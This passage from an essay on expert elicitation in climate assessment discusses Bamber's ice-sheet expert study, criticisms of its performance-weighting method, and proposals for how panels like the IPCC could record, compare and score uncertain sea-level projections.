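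The weighting method beat equal weighting in 44 of 45 earlier cases, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that researchers measured its success on the same questions they had used to set the weights. Bamber and colleagues reply that the method also does better on questions not used to set the weights. That answers the objection, but knowing how glaciers have behaved recently may not make someone good at predicting conditions in 2100.

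The weights also depended on the cutoff the organisers set. The cutoff with the best score would have left only two experts. The organisers chose a looser one to keep people from both workshops, which made the ranges somewhat wider.

Experts' errors can also share a cause. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) argues, about a different elicitation, that experts who have talked to one another cannot give independent judgements, and that people with similar backgrounds tend to give similar answers. Bamber's group thought recent research on collapsing ice cliffs had probably contributed to the high estimates. Bamber (2022) later called the relevance of that process to today's Antarctica "unclear, and disputed". If it turns out not to matter, many of the experts' estimates will have been too high for the same reason.

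The elicitation is still better evidence of what experts think than a paragraph they had all agreed on would be, because it recorded each expert's private estimates. It can't establish that the IPCC's 2013 range was too low when it was published, since some of the research behind those estimates came later. Oppenheimer, a long-standing critic of the IPCC's treatment of ice sheets, also helped to design the study.

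### What assessment panels can do

Panels can reduce the need for outside corrections. A simple first step is to collect anonymous estimates before anyone speaks. Mastrandrea and colleagues gave IPCC authors similar advice, and also warned that estimates can stay too close to those in earlier reports. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) describes a procedure in which experts make their own estimates, discuss them, and estimate again, after which a formula averages the results.

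If panels kept their estimates from before and after discussion, researchers could test the suspicion that groups are more cautious than individuals. They would check whether discussion lowers estimates of danger more often than it raises them, and whether the earlier or later estimates prove more accurate. Bamber's workshops can't provide this test because the discussion came before the estimates.

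In the example of the five experts who could agree only that a large rise "cannot be excluded", publishing the spread of their opinions would preserve information that the agreed wording leaves out. Bamber's group published such a spread after asking its 22 experts why ice loss had accelerated. They largely agreed about Greenland, where 18 put the acceleration largely or entirely down to outside causes such as a warming climate, rather than natural variability. They were divided about West Antarctica, where seven favoured natural variability, seven favoured outside causes and eight gave the two equal weight.

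Panels should also state what they left out, preferably with a number. A sea level chart in the Sixth Assessment's final report has a separate dashed line for unlikely but severe ice loss, and the IPCC notes in the caption that this line is outside the "likely" range. A planner can use that line, whereas the written caveat of 2007 gave no figure for the worst case. But authors may not notice everything they left out. Rougier and Crucifix observed that experts often reveal a hidden assumption only after their forecast has failed. They recommended guided group sessions, often lasting several days, in which other scientists can expose such assumptions beforehand.

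Ord and his co-authors suggested a more adversarial check, in which a "blue" team makes an objective assessment, a "red" team tries to demonstrate the danger, and the two repeatedly criticise each other's work. This check is most valuable where the threshold formula favours early warning. But if the red team argues only for danger, reassuring findings will face harder scrutiny than alarming ones, the reverse of the asymmetry that Freudenburg and Muselli described. If a panel may be exaggerating, the red team needs to argue for safety instead. Either way, readers should treat the red team's report as a challenge to the blue team's estimate rather than average the two.

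Each assessment could include a table scoring all the projections in earlier ones, so that neither critics nor defenders could choose which to count. Verbal forecasts would be harder to score than numerical ones. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, noted that the IPCC had not updated its 2010 guidance on expressing uncertainty, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently. If "likely" means 70% in one chapter and 90% in another, their combined record is hard to interpret.

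Panels could also repeat old elicitations as measurements accumulate. In a trial described in *Scalable Delphi* (2026), AI models playing a panel of experts answered Bamber's questions with and without measurements made since 2018. Including the new measurements, which were close to the 2000–2010 trend, lowered the median estimates by about 20%. The researchers drew no conclusion from the size of the drop, and a few years of data reveal little about 2100.

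The IPCC scheduled outside review of the first draft of its next physical science report to end on 2 October 2026. More rounds of review will follow, so the authors still have time to add a table of past projections.
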